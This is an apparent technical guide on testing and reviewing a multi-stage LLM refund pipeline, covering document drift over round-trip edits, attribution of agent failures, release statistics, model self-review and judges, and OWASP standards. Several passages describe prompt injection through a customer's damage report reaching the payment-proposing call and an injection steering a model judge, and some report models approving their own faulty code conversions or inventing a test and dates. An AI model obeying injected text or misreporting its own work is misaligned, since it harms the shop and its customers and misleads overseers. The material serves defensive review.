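Each test starts with a real document and two instructions, the second of which should undo the first. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers don't need a correct answer for the split version. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with a fresh session for each.

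To score a result, code extracts the parts that matter and compares them with the original. For a recipe, it checks the ingredients, quantities, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

The researchers tested 19 models, which lost about 50% of the content on average after 20 interactions. The best three at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost about 25% on average. Newer models have since replaced those three. Models had already been improving fast, from 14.7% of the content kept by GPT 4o to 71.5% by GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

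Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields, so a good result on code is weak evidence that a model will edit a refund policy safely.

Counting entries before and after an edit will miss much of the damage. For the two Claude models, missing content explained only 22% to 27% of the loss in fields with countable entries. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

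### Why losses don't simply compound

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip, which consists of two interactions. If every round trip preserved the same share of what remained, 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, would be left after ten. The benchmark measured 71.5%. The same calculation is also wrong for other models, by different amounts.

| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
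|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but differed by nearly 16 points after 20. A short test can therefore be a poor guide to a long run, even for comparing models.

The loss was slower partly because most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a separate test on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 kept 66.9% with varied edits and 87.1% when it repeated a single edit ten times. A pipeline that makes a new kind of edit every time may lose more than the main results suggest.

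Another likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as for GPT 5.4. After ten, it is about 65%, because the easy half is still intact.

The actual losses were also uneven. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total loss came from round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points. GPT 5.4 had a drop that large in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If each round trip carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs would have had at least one such drop within ten round trips (1 − 0.861¹⁰), but the measured figure was 55.2%.

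The document kept getting worse, however, when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 kept 58.7%, far more than the about 5% that simple compounding predicts.

Drift in conversations may level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared the word predictions of three older open models with those of GPT-4.1 as a conversation went on. The differences stayed within a limited range, and reminding the models of the goal usually reduced the differences. But the conversations were short, and a difference from GPT-4.1 isn't necessarily an error. The models could also still see the earlier conversation, whereas a model editing a damaged document may have no copy of the missing content.

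Suppose each of the refund pipeline's three stages is right in 95% of cases, measured on the inputs it really receives. If errors are independent, all three stages will be right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). That figure rises to 95% if all the errors fall on the same confusing messages, and drops to 85% if no two errors fall on the same message. The team can't tell from the stage scores how much the errors overlap. If it measured those scores on tidy inputs, the real figure could be below 85%. To find the real figure, the shop has to test complete cases, from the customer's message to the payment and reply.

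### Carrying the original forward safely

The decision call should receive the customer's message and the relevant policy along with the record. It doesn't need every old case note or product description. In DELEGATE-52, removing related but unnecessary documents raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

The stage contract should specify what happens if the record and the original message disagree. If the record is marked "unopened" but the message reads "I've opened the box", the pipeline should stop and pass the case to staff. Otherwise, the model may use one version without reporting the conflict.

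Showing the original again also brings back any hostile text in it. In the earlier example, only the first call read the altered damage report. If the shop also shows it to the second call, the attacker's instruction reaches the model that proposes payments. The shop therefore needs the code checks on the amount, approval and destination in place before it makes this change.

The shop can safely repeat its own policy as long as customers and suppliers can't edit that policy. For customer text, the shop could use a separate model call with no tools to compare the record with the message. Code should let that call hold a payment but never approve one. A hostile message might still cause the call to accept a false record, but the payment would have to pass the same code checks as before.

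The comparison works best if the checking call writes its own record from the message before it sees the existing one. Bu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which a model's software tests found 25% of faults when it wrote them independently of the code, but 14% when it wrote them after the code. A checker that starts from the existing record may likewise repeat that record's mistakes.

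### Comparing versions and limiting edits

Before testing a hand-over, the reviewer should list the conditions that must survive it. In the refund pipeline, these include:

- exceptions and negatives, such as "unless opened" and "not yet delivered";
- limits with their units, such as 30 days from delivery;
- who made each claim, and how certain they were;
- actions already taken, such as an earlier refund.

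Code can compare item numbers, amounts and dates before and after each hand-over. It can also flag different cases that produce the same note. In one of Bu and colleagues' pipelines, the middle stages turned 200 different problems into 124 to 171 different messages, depending on the model. Some cases may legitimately produce the same note, so staff should read a sample of the matches.

For conditions written in prose, the reviewer can prepare questions with known answers, such as "Did the customer open the box?", and have someone answer them from the note alone. Asking a model whether two versions mean the same thing takes less work but is unreliable. When Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to compare documents of similar length, its scores explained less than 25% of the variation in the benchmark's own scores.

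Small edits reduce the amount of text that can change by accident. To update a return period in a policy, the model can quote the old passage and supply its replacement, and code can change only that passage. The reviewer can then see what changed. If the quoted text doesn't match the policy, code should reject the edit and limit retries, or the pipeline may get stuck as Gemini CLI did.

DELEGATE-52 doesn't directly test this practice. Giving GPT 5.4 tools to read and write files and run code lowered its final score from 71.5% to 68.3%, but the tools didn't require small edits, and in 49% of tasks GPT 5.4 wrote files directly instead of editing them with code. A separate test does support giving the model less text at a time. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those with about 10,000.

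### Running round-trip tests

The shop can run its own round-trip tests on copies of its files. For example, the model could split a month of case notes by product, then merge them back in date order. Code would compare every case number, amount and decision with the original.

The test needs enough documents to catch rare but serious failures. If a model badly damages 13.9% of documents in one round trip, as GPT 5.4 did, a test on five documents would miss the problem about 47% of the time, and a test on 20 would miss it about 5% of the time. The shop should look at the worst results as well as the average, since one ruined policy matters more than slight changes to many case notes.

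A good score after the merge doesn't prove that the model split the notes correctly. If it leaves half of them unsorted, merging them again is easier. In a check of the DELEGATE-52 runs, a model classified about one edit in six as only partly complete. The reviewer should therefore inspect the split files too, which also helps show whether the split or the merge caused a bad result.

Round trips can't test a summary, because a summary leaves things out on purpose. They work for some other edits only if the model saves extra information. For instance, sorting notes by product loses their original order unless the pipeline records it in a separate file.

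## Finding the stage where a failure began

When a refund goes wrong, the shop has to decide which stage to change. The log may contain several errors, and the first one that staff notice may have had no effect on the result.

### Four steps in one failed refund

Suppose a customer writes, "The £90 blue item arrived broken, please refund my card", and receives £40. The pipeline now passes the message to both of its first two calls, and code looks up the price of whichever item the second call returns.

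| Step | What happens | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretation | The first call records the right item but gives the reason as "changed mind" | First wrong step |
| 2. Decision | The second call treats the item as damaged, but names the £40 item in the payment call | Decisive step |
| 3. Payment | Code looks up the price, finds it below the approval limit and pays £40 | Cheapest place for a repair |
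| 4. Reply | The third call confirms a £40 refund, and the customer complains | Step where the fault becomes visible |

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Here it is step 2. Correcting the reason at step 1 wouldn't have changed the result, because the second call had read the message and treated the item as damaged anyway.

The code at step 3 worked as intended, but it is still the easiest place to fix the problem. The check suggested earlier, which compares the payment call with the record, would block every mismatch, while a new instruction to the model would only make wrong items less common. Staff who start from the complaint will see the reply at step 4 first, but that reply reports the payment accurately.

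Later steps often look worse than the error that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. A plausible but wrong tool argument can lead to a series of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately may then pick the last retry as the source of the failure.

The decisive step can also lie between two steps that look fine. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to count the films shared by two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it while comparing the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. Step 16 was decisive because the final answer followed from that comparison.

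Some failures can't be fixed by correcting a single step. If the record names the wrong item and the reply separately gives an invented arrival date, correcting one error leaves the other. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result.

### What the log has to contain

To find the decisive step, the shop has to replay the run, so the log should contain:

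- the exact prompt for each call, including tool descriptions and anything else the harness added;
- the model's raw reply, before any parsing or repair, and every retry;
- the model's settings and the versions of the model, prompts, code and policy;
- every tool call, with its arguments and result;
- the records the pipeline read, as they were at the time.

A rerun needs the original model and policy versions, because newer ones would test a different pipeline. It also needs the records as they were when the run began, because the order now shows a £40 refund that didn't exist then.

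Chen and colleagues found that bugs at the boundary between model and harness are hard to reproduce when they depend on a long context, the state of the user's files or one particular reply. They advise developers to ask users to record and share this information. A full log also contains customers' messages and order details, so the shop should limit who can read it and how long it is stored.

### Replacing one output at a time

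The reviewer compares each stage's input and output with its contract and lists every mismatch as a suspect. Each suspect then gets its own test:

1. Keep everything before the suspect stage as it was.
2. Replace that stage's output with a correct one.
3. Rerun the later stages several times, using a payment tool that moves no money.
4. Rerun them the same number of times with the original output, for comparison.

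After correcting the record, the reviewer has to rerun the later stages. If the reviewer kept the old payment call, the shop would still pay £40. The reviewer can reuse saved tool results only while the new run makes the same calls as the old one. Once the calls differ, a simulated tool has to supply the results.

For the £40 refund, the results might look like this.

| Output replaced | Successful reruns with the original output | Successful reruns with the corrected output |
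|---|---|---|
| Reason in the record | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Item in the payment call | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wording of the reply | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A model can give different replies to the same prompt. Here, the second call returns the right item in about half of the reruns even when the reason is still wrong. If the reviewer corrected the reason and reran the pipeline once, the correction would seem to work about half the time, although it has little or no effect. Five reruns would all succeed by luck only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

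A single rerun can also make a working correction look like a failure. In one of the 20 reruns with the right item in the payment call, the reply included a made-up arrival date. If that had been the only rerun, the reviewer might have ruled out the decisive step.

### Counting rescues across 100 failures

Suppose the shop repeats this test on 100 failed requests. It counts a failure as rescued if nearly all reruns succeed with the corrected output but not with the original. Correcting the interpretation alone rescues 50 failures, the decision alone 40, and the output alone 25.

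These figures add up to 115 because some failures have more than one possible rescue.

| Corrections that work by themselves | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation only | 20 | The record names the wrong item, which affects both the payment and the reply |
| Decision only | 15 | The record is right, but the model refuses a valid claim |
| Output only | 20 | The reply promises the money in three days |
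| Interpretation or decision | 25 | The record gives the wrong reason, so the model refuses the refund |
| Interpretation or output | 5 | The wrong reason doesn't affect the payment, but the reply repeats it |
| None | 15 | The record names the wrong item, and the reply also invents an arrival date |

The three totals count 30 failures twice and leave out 15, and 115 − 30 + 15 = 100.

In 25 cases, correcting either the interpretation or the decision fixes the failure, so the reruns can't show which stage caused it. Dividing 50 by 115 and attributing 43% of the failures to interpretation would therefore be a mistake. Counting decisive steps instead gives 50 for interpretation, 15 for the decision, 20 for the output and 15 with no single step. These figures add up to 100 only because the definition assigns every tie to the earlier stage.

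The totals also depend on how the stages connect. Suppose the shop changed the third call to take the item from the payment result instead of the record. Correcting the decision would then also fix the 20 failures in the first row, so the decision stage's total would rise from 40 to 60 even though that stage would be no worse than before.

The totals are more useful for planning repairs, as long as the shop keeps track of the overlaps. In this example, 65 failures can be rescued at interpretation, at the decision or at either. From the totals of 50 and 40 alone, the shop could tell only that this number was between 50 and 90. The totals are also upper limits on what a repair could rescue, because the reviewer inserted perfect outputs. A new prompt that prevents 60% of the interpretation errors might rescue about 30 of the 50.

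### How well automatic attribution works

Replaying three calls is manageable, but an agent's log can have more than 100 steps. Automatic attribution uses a program, usually built around a language model, to read the log of a failed run and identify the decisive step and the agent that took it.

Many studies test this on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent and step responsible for the failure. It has 126 short runs of at most ten turns and 58 longer ones, which average 52 turns by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' count.

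*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like. It selects the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run and passes them, along with the steps directly connected to them, to a model that makes the final choice. Combined with CORRECT, an existing attribution method, DuoTrace identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 50.0%, compared with 62.5% and 41.9% for CORRECT alone. Step accuracy with the filter was 58.7% on the short runs and 31.0% on the long ones.

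Naming the agent where a failure began is easier than naming the step, because one agent may take many steps. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not report agent accuracy, partly because a method can score well by guessing the agent that acts most often.

AgentScope turns the log into a graph, checks it for ten types of failure, and chooses the error that best explains the outcome. Its developers tested it on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs they made by adding faults to successful runs. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the exact step where the failure began in 28.4% to 31.4% of cases. The same models found it in only 2.0% to 3.6% of cases when they judged the whole log at once without AgentScope.

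| Method | Test set | Exact step | Exact step, plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (Zhang and colleagues) | Who&When | 50.0% | 16.3% to 32.6% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (Zhang and colleagues) | RealWorld | 22.9% | 5.2% to 7.3% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When | 48.9% to 52.7% | 14.7% to 17.9% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 76.3% to 80.3% | 68.3% to 71.7% |
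| AgentScope (Bi and colleagues) | AgentErrata | 28.4% to 31.4% | 2.0% to 3.6% |

The 50.0% and the 28.4% to 31.4% come from different test sets, and accuracy depends heavily on the test set, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. When Deng and colleagues used the same three models as plain judges on both of their sets, accuracy was below 18% on one and above 68% on the other.

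Part of such a difference may come from how researchers produce the failures. When they insert a fault, they know where the error is, but the insertion can also leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with any reasoning locates the inserted error in 99.7% of the ALFAgent runs. Deng and colleagues' 300 runs appear to include some from ALFAgent, which may have helped the plain judges.

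AgentErrata also favours AgentScope, because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten types of failure that their method looks for. On Who&When, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did about as well as a simple judge that read the log step by step. AgentScope found 25.4% of the decisive steps in the short runs, and the judge found 25.4% or 26.2%, depending on whether the models saw the correct answer to the task.

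Plain judges have also improved. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When runs. The models found the exact step in 42.9% to 52.4% of the short runs and 25.0% to 39.3% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of 63 short and 28 long runs, in which case GPT-5.6 Terra would have found the exact step in about 47% of all runs, close to DuoTrace's 50.0% with an older model. The three-point gap means little because the samples are small and the test runs differ.

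### Why annotators disagree

These scores treat one marked step, or sometimes a few, as correct. Careful annotators can choose different decisive steps because they have to imagine how the rest of the run would have gone after a correction. In the refund example, someone who expected the wrong reason to affect the second call might choose step 1.

Annotators may also follow different definitions. According to Bi and colleagues, Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the error with the greatest effect on the outcome. They examined cases where AgentScope with GPT-5.1 had "missed" the marked step and found that many of its choices were later steps in the same chain of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead targets the earliest step at which a run went off course in a way that led to failure. It counts an answer as a real disagreement with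 Who&When only if the chosen step comes after the marked one.

Models also disagree about the root cause of a failure. In *ReCast* (2026), three models each chose a root cause for each of 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers matched in 766 runs (51%), and two of the three matched in another 346 (23%). The other 384 (26%) went to manual review. Even a unanimous answer could be wrong, since the models may share a bias towards conspicuous errors.

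For now, automatic attribution is better at suggesting where to look than at identifying the cause. DeFA chose a step within three of the marked one in 69.0% to 71.7% of Who&When runs, though a plain judge did about as well (60.9% to 72.8%). A reviewer with a long log could test the suggested step and its neighbours by replacing their outputs.

### Whether to repair the harness or the model

People who agree on the decisive step may still disagree about the repair. Chen and colleagues examined what users and developers proposed for the 255 boundary bugs. Users complained about the harness or submitted a code change for it in 168 cases (66%), blamed only the model in 7, and took no position in the other 80.

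Developers merged a change to the harness for 62 bugs (24%) and attributed 39 (15%) to the model. They discussed another 116 (46%), for example by asking for more information, but took no clear position on where the repair belonged. They didn't respond to the remaining 38.

The 66% partly reflects what users can change, because anyone can propose an edit to an open-source harness but users can't retrain the model. Users blamed the harness while developers blamed the model in only 19 cases (7%). Slow or unclear responses were more common. Users had written a code change for 114 of the bugs, and 43 of those ended with a merged change.

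The main reason to repair the harness is that its developers control it and can test a fix before the model changes. A check in code also works whatever caused the model's error. For example, Gemini CLI's developers added protection against infinite loops, which can stop a loop even if nobody knows why the model keeps repeating itself. Some faults are also in the harness itself, such as passing a commit message through a shell.

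The argument for improving the model is that code can't anticipate every misreading, and each new check needs maintenance and may block valid work. In the Codex case where the agent's progress message ended its turn, a user suggested that the program notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that there was little the team could do except improve the model through training. A notice would have let the user know to restart the work, but it wouldn't have made the agent finish.

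On the model side, the shop can only change the prompt or switch models. It can use the same saved failure to test repairs to the harness and repairs on the model side. It tests the harness by feeding in the recorded bad reply, as Chen and colleagues suggest, so there is no need to wait for the model to repeat the mistake. To test the model, it sends the saved prompt many times and counts the errors.

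The recorded payment call for the £40 refund has the wrong item, and the new check should block such calls every time. But if the current model makes this mistake in half of its replies to that prompt, the check will send half of such requests to staff, at £7 each. A newer model that makes the mistake in 2% of replies would remove most of that cost, but the shop would still need the check for that 2%.

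## Deciding whether the pipeline is fit to release or change

After repairing the payment call, the shop has to decide whether to use the whole pipeline with real customers. It should set a condition for each part of the review before testing starts, and release the pipeline only if all the conditions are met. It can't average the stage results, because perfect replies don't make up for wrong payments.

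| Part of the review | Evidence needed | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Map and contracts | A saved prompt for every call, with the possible authors of each passage, and a contract for every stage | Lead developer |
| Interpretation | Results on real messages and on paired requests with one detail removed | Head of customer service |
| Hidden instructions | Attack runs in which the hostile text reached the model, and a record of what code blocked | Security lead |
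| Choice of action | Tests of every code check, and a replay of past requests that moves no money | Finance manager |
| Output | Replies compared with payment records claim by claim, and the results of deliberate failures | Head of customer service |
| Hand-overs | Pairs of messages that should lead to different records, and complete runs from message to reply | A tester who didn't build the pipeline |
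| Whole pipeline | Everything above, with a list of known faults | The manager whose budget pays for mistakes |

People should sign only for evidence they can judge. The head of customer service knows what customers mean by "like last time" but probably can't tell whether two simultaneous requests could both be paid. The final signature should come from someone who can refuse the release and will be held responsible for any losses.

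### What a clean test proves

Suppose the shop tests 300 requests and finds no failures. The failure rate may still be above zero. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A pipeline with a higher failure rate than that would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of requests gives nearly the same answer.

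| Requests tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If each failure is a wrong payment that costs £60, 100 of them cost £6,000. A single failure among the 300 requests would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. (These are one-sided bounds. The 8.2% given earlier for 43 test attacks came from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided figure would be 6.7%.)

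The calculation assumes independent runs, so ten runs of each of 30 messages don't count as 300 requests. If every message either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information and the bound is 9.5%.

It also assumes that the shop chose its test requests at random from the kind the pipeline will receive. Designers tend to write cases they have already thought of, and they have usually built the pipeline to handle those. Suppose a designer writes 300 messages that all name the item clearly, and the pipeline passes every one. By the shop's earlier estimate, 3% of real requests lead to the wrong item, mostly because two items fit. The 1% bound holds for clearly worded messages, but not for the full range of messages customers send. A random sample of 300 real messages would include about nine of these failures, and the chance of it including none is less than 1 in 9,000 (0.97³⁰⁰).

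Invented cases are still worth running because they cover dangers that a random sample would rarely include, such as a payment call with no item number. The shop should report their results separately and leave them out of the failure rate.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a test case passes in 90% of runs, it passes three in a row about 73% of the time (0.9³), a measure benchmarks often call pass^3. It passes at least one of three 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³), often called pass@3. A reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge how reliable the pipeline is.

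At least one success in several attempts is enough when there is a way to identify the successful one. A coding agent, for example, can write three versions of a function and keep the one that passes its tests. The refund pipeline pays on its first attempt, so the shop needs to know how often all attempts succeed when the same request is repeated.

Comparing the two figures also helps to explain the failures. The table shows two sets of 100 cases with the same average.

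| Pattern of failures | One run | All three runs | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| 90 cases always succeed and 10 always fail | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If ten cases always fail, staff should find out what they have in common. If every case fails occasionally, there may be no common cause in the messages, and a code check before payment is probably the better fix.

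Three clean runs are weak evidence that any one case works reliably. If a case succeeds 90% of the time, the shop would have to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### What each kind of reviewer can find

The shop can inspect the code, read the prompts, have people read samples of the output, or have a model judge it.

| Reviewer | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
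| Code inspection and static analysis | Missing checks, unsafe repairs, a tool that accepts a missing item number | Faults that depend on what the model replies |
| Prompt review | Contradictory rules, undefined terms, passages from unknown authors | Whether the model follows the wording |
| People reading samples | Misread requests, misleading replies | Rare faults, and plausible errors late in a shift |
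| Models judging outputs | Obvious mismatches across thousands of cases | Errors that the judge would make too, and hostile text aimed at the judge |

Static analysis is practical to run on every change, but the scanner for poor practices described earlier missed more than a quarter of them. Inspecting components separately also misses faults that spread from one to another. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a formatting error in ordinary code produces a bad prompt, which leads to an abnormal reply.

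They also suggest a way to repeat tests when wording varies from run to run. The tester writes many versions of one request and checks that the behaviour stays the same, without requiring identical output. In their example, a model gets 100 equivalent descriptions of functions and must produce correct code for at least 95%. The shop could do this with "arrived broken", "came in two pieces" and "smashed when I opened it", which should all lead to the damaged-goods rules.

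### When a model checks its own work

Having the same model review its own output takes fewer resources than the other options. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) tested how well this works on code, where a program's results show whether its meaning has changed.

They wrote 60 functions of up to ten lines in Python 2, an old version of the language, and asked 11 models to convert them to Python 3 without changing their behaviour. Twenty functions contained a semantic trap, an expression that can run in both versions but give different results. For example, 5/2 is 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. Another twenty used old features with a clear replacement, and twenty controls needed no real change. Each model converted every function with three prompts, for a total of 1,980 conversions.

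| Type of function | Conversions | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic trap | 660 | 39.7% |
| Old feature with a clear replacement | 660 | 12.7% |
| Control | 660 | 7.0% |

Traps involving numbers were the worst, at 57%. On a few of them, at least 8 of the 11 models failed whichever prompt the researchers used, so a second model may well repeat the first one's mistake. Two models account for about 40 of the 46 changed controls, while the other nine changed about 1% of theirs.

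A short, direct prompt led to changed behaviour in about 19% of all conversions. A more formal prompt that mentioned the programs relying on the code led to changed behaviour in about 32%, although someone reviewing the prompts by eye would probably have preferred it.

The scoring also made a large difference. Treating 2 and 2.0 as equal would have lowered the 39.7% to about 26.7%, hiding changes that can matter to other programs. A simpler parser would have raised the control figure from 7.0% to about 23%, because it would have missed code surrounded by an explanation. A team should therefore read some of its failed tests before attributing the failures to the model.

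The researchers then showed each model the original function and its own conversion, without saying who had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 trap conversions whose behaviour had changed (31.7%). One model approved all of its own changed conversions. In one case, it correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, but concluded that the behaviour was the same because both programs used the same division sign.

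Six models caught all of their own changes, according to the paper's table (its text says five). But the paper doesn't report how often the models rejected correct conversions, and a model that rejected everything would also have caught every change.

Discarding every trap conversion that the model flagged would have cut the share with changed behaviour from 39.7% to 17.3% at best (83 of the remaining 481). Self-review can therefore remove many errors, but a model's approval of its own work is a poor reason to release it.

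Most of the models Reddy and colleagues tested are old, and the reviewing models could only read the code. Running 5/2 in both versions would reveal the difference immediately, but the study didn't test reviewers with tools, or panels of different models. It also reports that more capable or expensive models weren't reliably better, but the range of error rates in the text doesn't match the one in the table, so that finding is less certain.

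### Using another model as the judge

A separate judge avoids some of these problems but has others. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, compared automatic scoring methods with human labels for 12,500 code comments that models had written in five languages. Model judges agreed with people more than the other methods did, but they still could not reliably detect important errors of language and meaning. They were also unstable across languages and tended to be too critical. The shop should test the judge on Polish messages if some of its customers write in Polish.

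Katzy and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to output from their own model family and changed their rankings when the answers were reordered. Using a judge from another family and running each comparison in both orders should reduce these biases.

Attackers can also target the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the security of model judges, including one on a prompt injection that makes the judge select the attacker's answer. In the refund pipeline, an attacker whose damage report misleads the payment call might also use it to tell the judge that the case is in order. Like the checking call described earlier, the judge should be able to hold a payment but never approve one.

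The shop can test the judge with planted errors, just as it tests staff approvals. Suppose the judge catches 34 of 40, or 85%, with a plausible range of about 70% to 94%. If it then reads 300 new runs and flags none, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2% (0.99% ÷ 0.85), or 1.4% if the judge catches only 70% of errors. If it catches none of the planted errors, as one model did in Reddy and colleagues' test, its 300 approvals are no evidence that the failure rate is low.

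### What the standards ask for

Published standards can provide part of the shop's checklist, but most focus on security. OWASP publishes two lists of risks and one set of testable requirements relevant to this pipeline.

OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, based, it says, on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the new order, with prompt injection still first. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the edition keeps the same ten categories but reorders eight of them. Excessive agency, which includes giving a model more permissions than it needs, rose to third, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. That fall is a weak reason for the shop to worry less about output handling, since its replies go straight to customers'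 email programs.

The separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025. Its categories include goal hijack, tool misuse and cascading failures, according to Polygraf AI, a software company.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) sets out what to test. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, each assigned to one of three levels, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, by Beard, describes the standard's requirements for agents, such as limits on loops, human approval for actions with serious effects and a way to stop the agent.

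The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, deals with governance. OWASP presents AISVS as the source of the testable controls that NIST's framework refers to. The shop could use the framework to decide who is responsible for a risk, but would need something more specific to test a stage of the pipeline.

The lists name risks while AISVS names controls, so the matches below are approximate.

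| What the review checks | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agent Top 10 (2025) | AISVS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: hidden instructions | Prompt injection | Goal hijack, memory poisoning | Input validation, screening of tool responses | Good |
| Interpretation: unsupported assumptions about the request | No category | No category | No chapter | None specific |
| Decision: actions beyond the pipeline's authority | Excessive agency | Tool misuse, identity abuse | Approval, permission checks, limits on loops | Good |
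| Decision: a permitted action on the wrong item | Excessive agency, in part | Tool misuse, in part | Approval, in part | Partial |
| Output: text that another program runs or loads | Improper output handling | Code execution | Output control | Good |
| Output: false or unsupported statements | Misinformation | Trust exploitation, in part | Output control, in part | Partial |
| Hand-overs: semantic drift | No category | Cascading failures, in part | No chapter | Very little |

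OWASP's *Preface* to a draft of AISVS helps explain the gaps. Every requirement has to reduce a security, privacy or safety risk, and controls that serve only operational or business aims are out of scope. Refunding the wrong blue item may cost the shop £60, but it looks like a business problem because it involves no attacker and no leaked data.

FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, comes closer in a draft catalogue of threats, which lists a model's misreading of an ambiguous prompt as one cause of unintended actions. But the output checks it requires cover format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content, and a well-formed record for the wrong item would pass all four.

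Unsupported statements in replies get more attention. *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, a draft AISVS chapter, requires systems to flag confident factual claims when the model hasn't first used a relevant tool, which could catch the browser test that Codex invented. The draft also requires them to trace each sourced claim in an answer to a retrieved passage and flag any claim without support, which could catch a promise that money will arrive in three days. This second requirement is at Level 3, though, so a shop aiming for Level 2 could leave it out.

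The same draft calls for systems to block answers when confidence is low. This won't help much with a model that reports 95% confidence and is wrong 30% of the time.

Tracing claims to a source can also reveal drift in the final answer. It wouldn't cover the internal note "unopened policy applies", which the next call took as a fact about the headphones. The shop therefore needs requirements of its own, and it can write them in the testable form that AISVS uses:

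- Verify that the pipeline asks the customer whenever more than one item on the order fits the message.
- Verify that two messages lead to different records if they differ in a fact that the policy depends on.

### Which changes reopen which checks

A release decision applies only to the version the team tested. Ordinary change control assumes that somebody starts each change, but Kovrr's *Change Control for AI* (2026) points out that a provider can revise a hosted model without telling its customers. Adding a document to the store that a model searches can also change the model's output without a new software release.

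Existing rules mostly concern the model. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which publishes security standards, calls for a review of AI threats before a new model goes live, at least every six months after that, and after any security incident involving the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* lists updates, retraining and changes in use as examples of events that should trigger an audit.

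The shop will probably change its prompts and parser more often than its model. Staff would soon start skipping the review if they had to repeat all of it after every small edit, so each type of change should require repeating only the checks whose results it could affect.

| Change | Checks to repeat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every test that calls the model, including attacks and repeated runs | Any reading, choice or wording may change |
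| Prompt | The stage that uses it, the later stages and attacks on that call | A new sentence can change the record that later calls receive |
| Tool description | Choice of tool, arguments, permissions and attacks | The model reads the description as part of its prompt |
| Retrieved sources, such as policies or product descriptions | Every stage that reads them, attacks and the conditions that must survive hand-overs | A new exception may get lost, or a supplier may have added an instruction |
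| Parser | Saved replies, including empty and incomplete ones, then complete runs where the parsed result differs | The same reply may now produce a different value |
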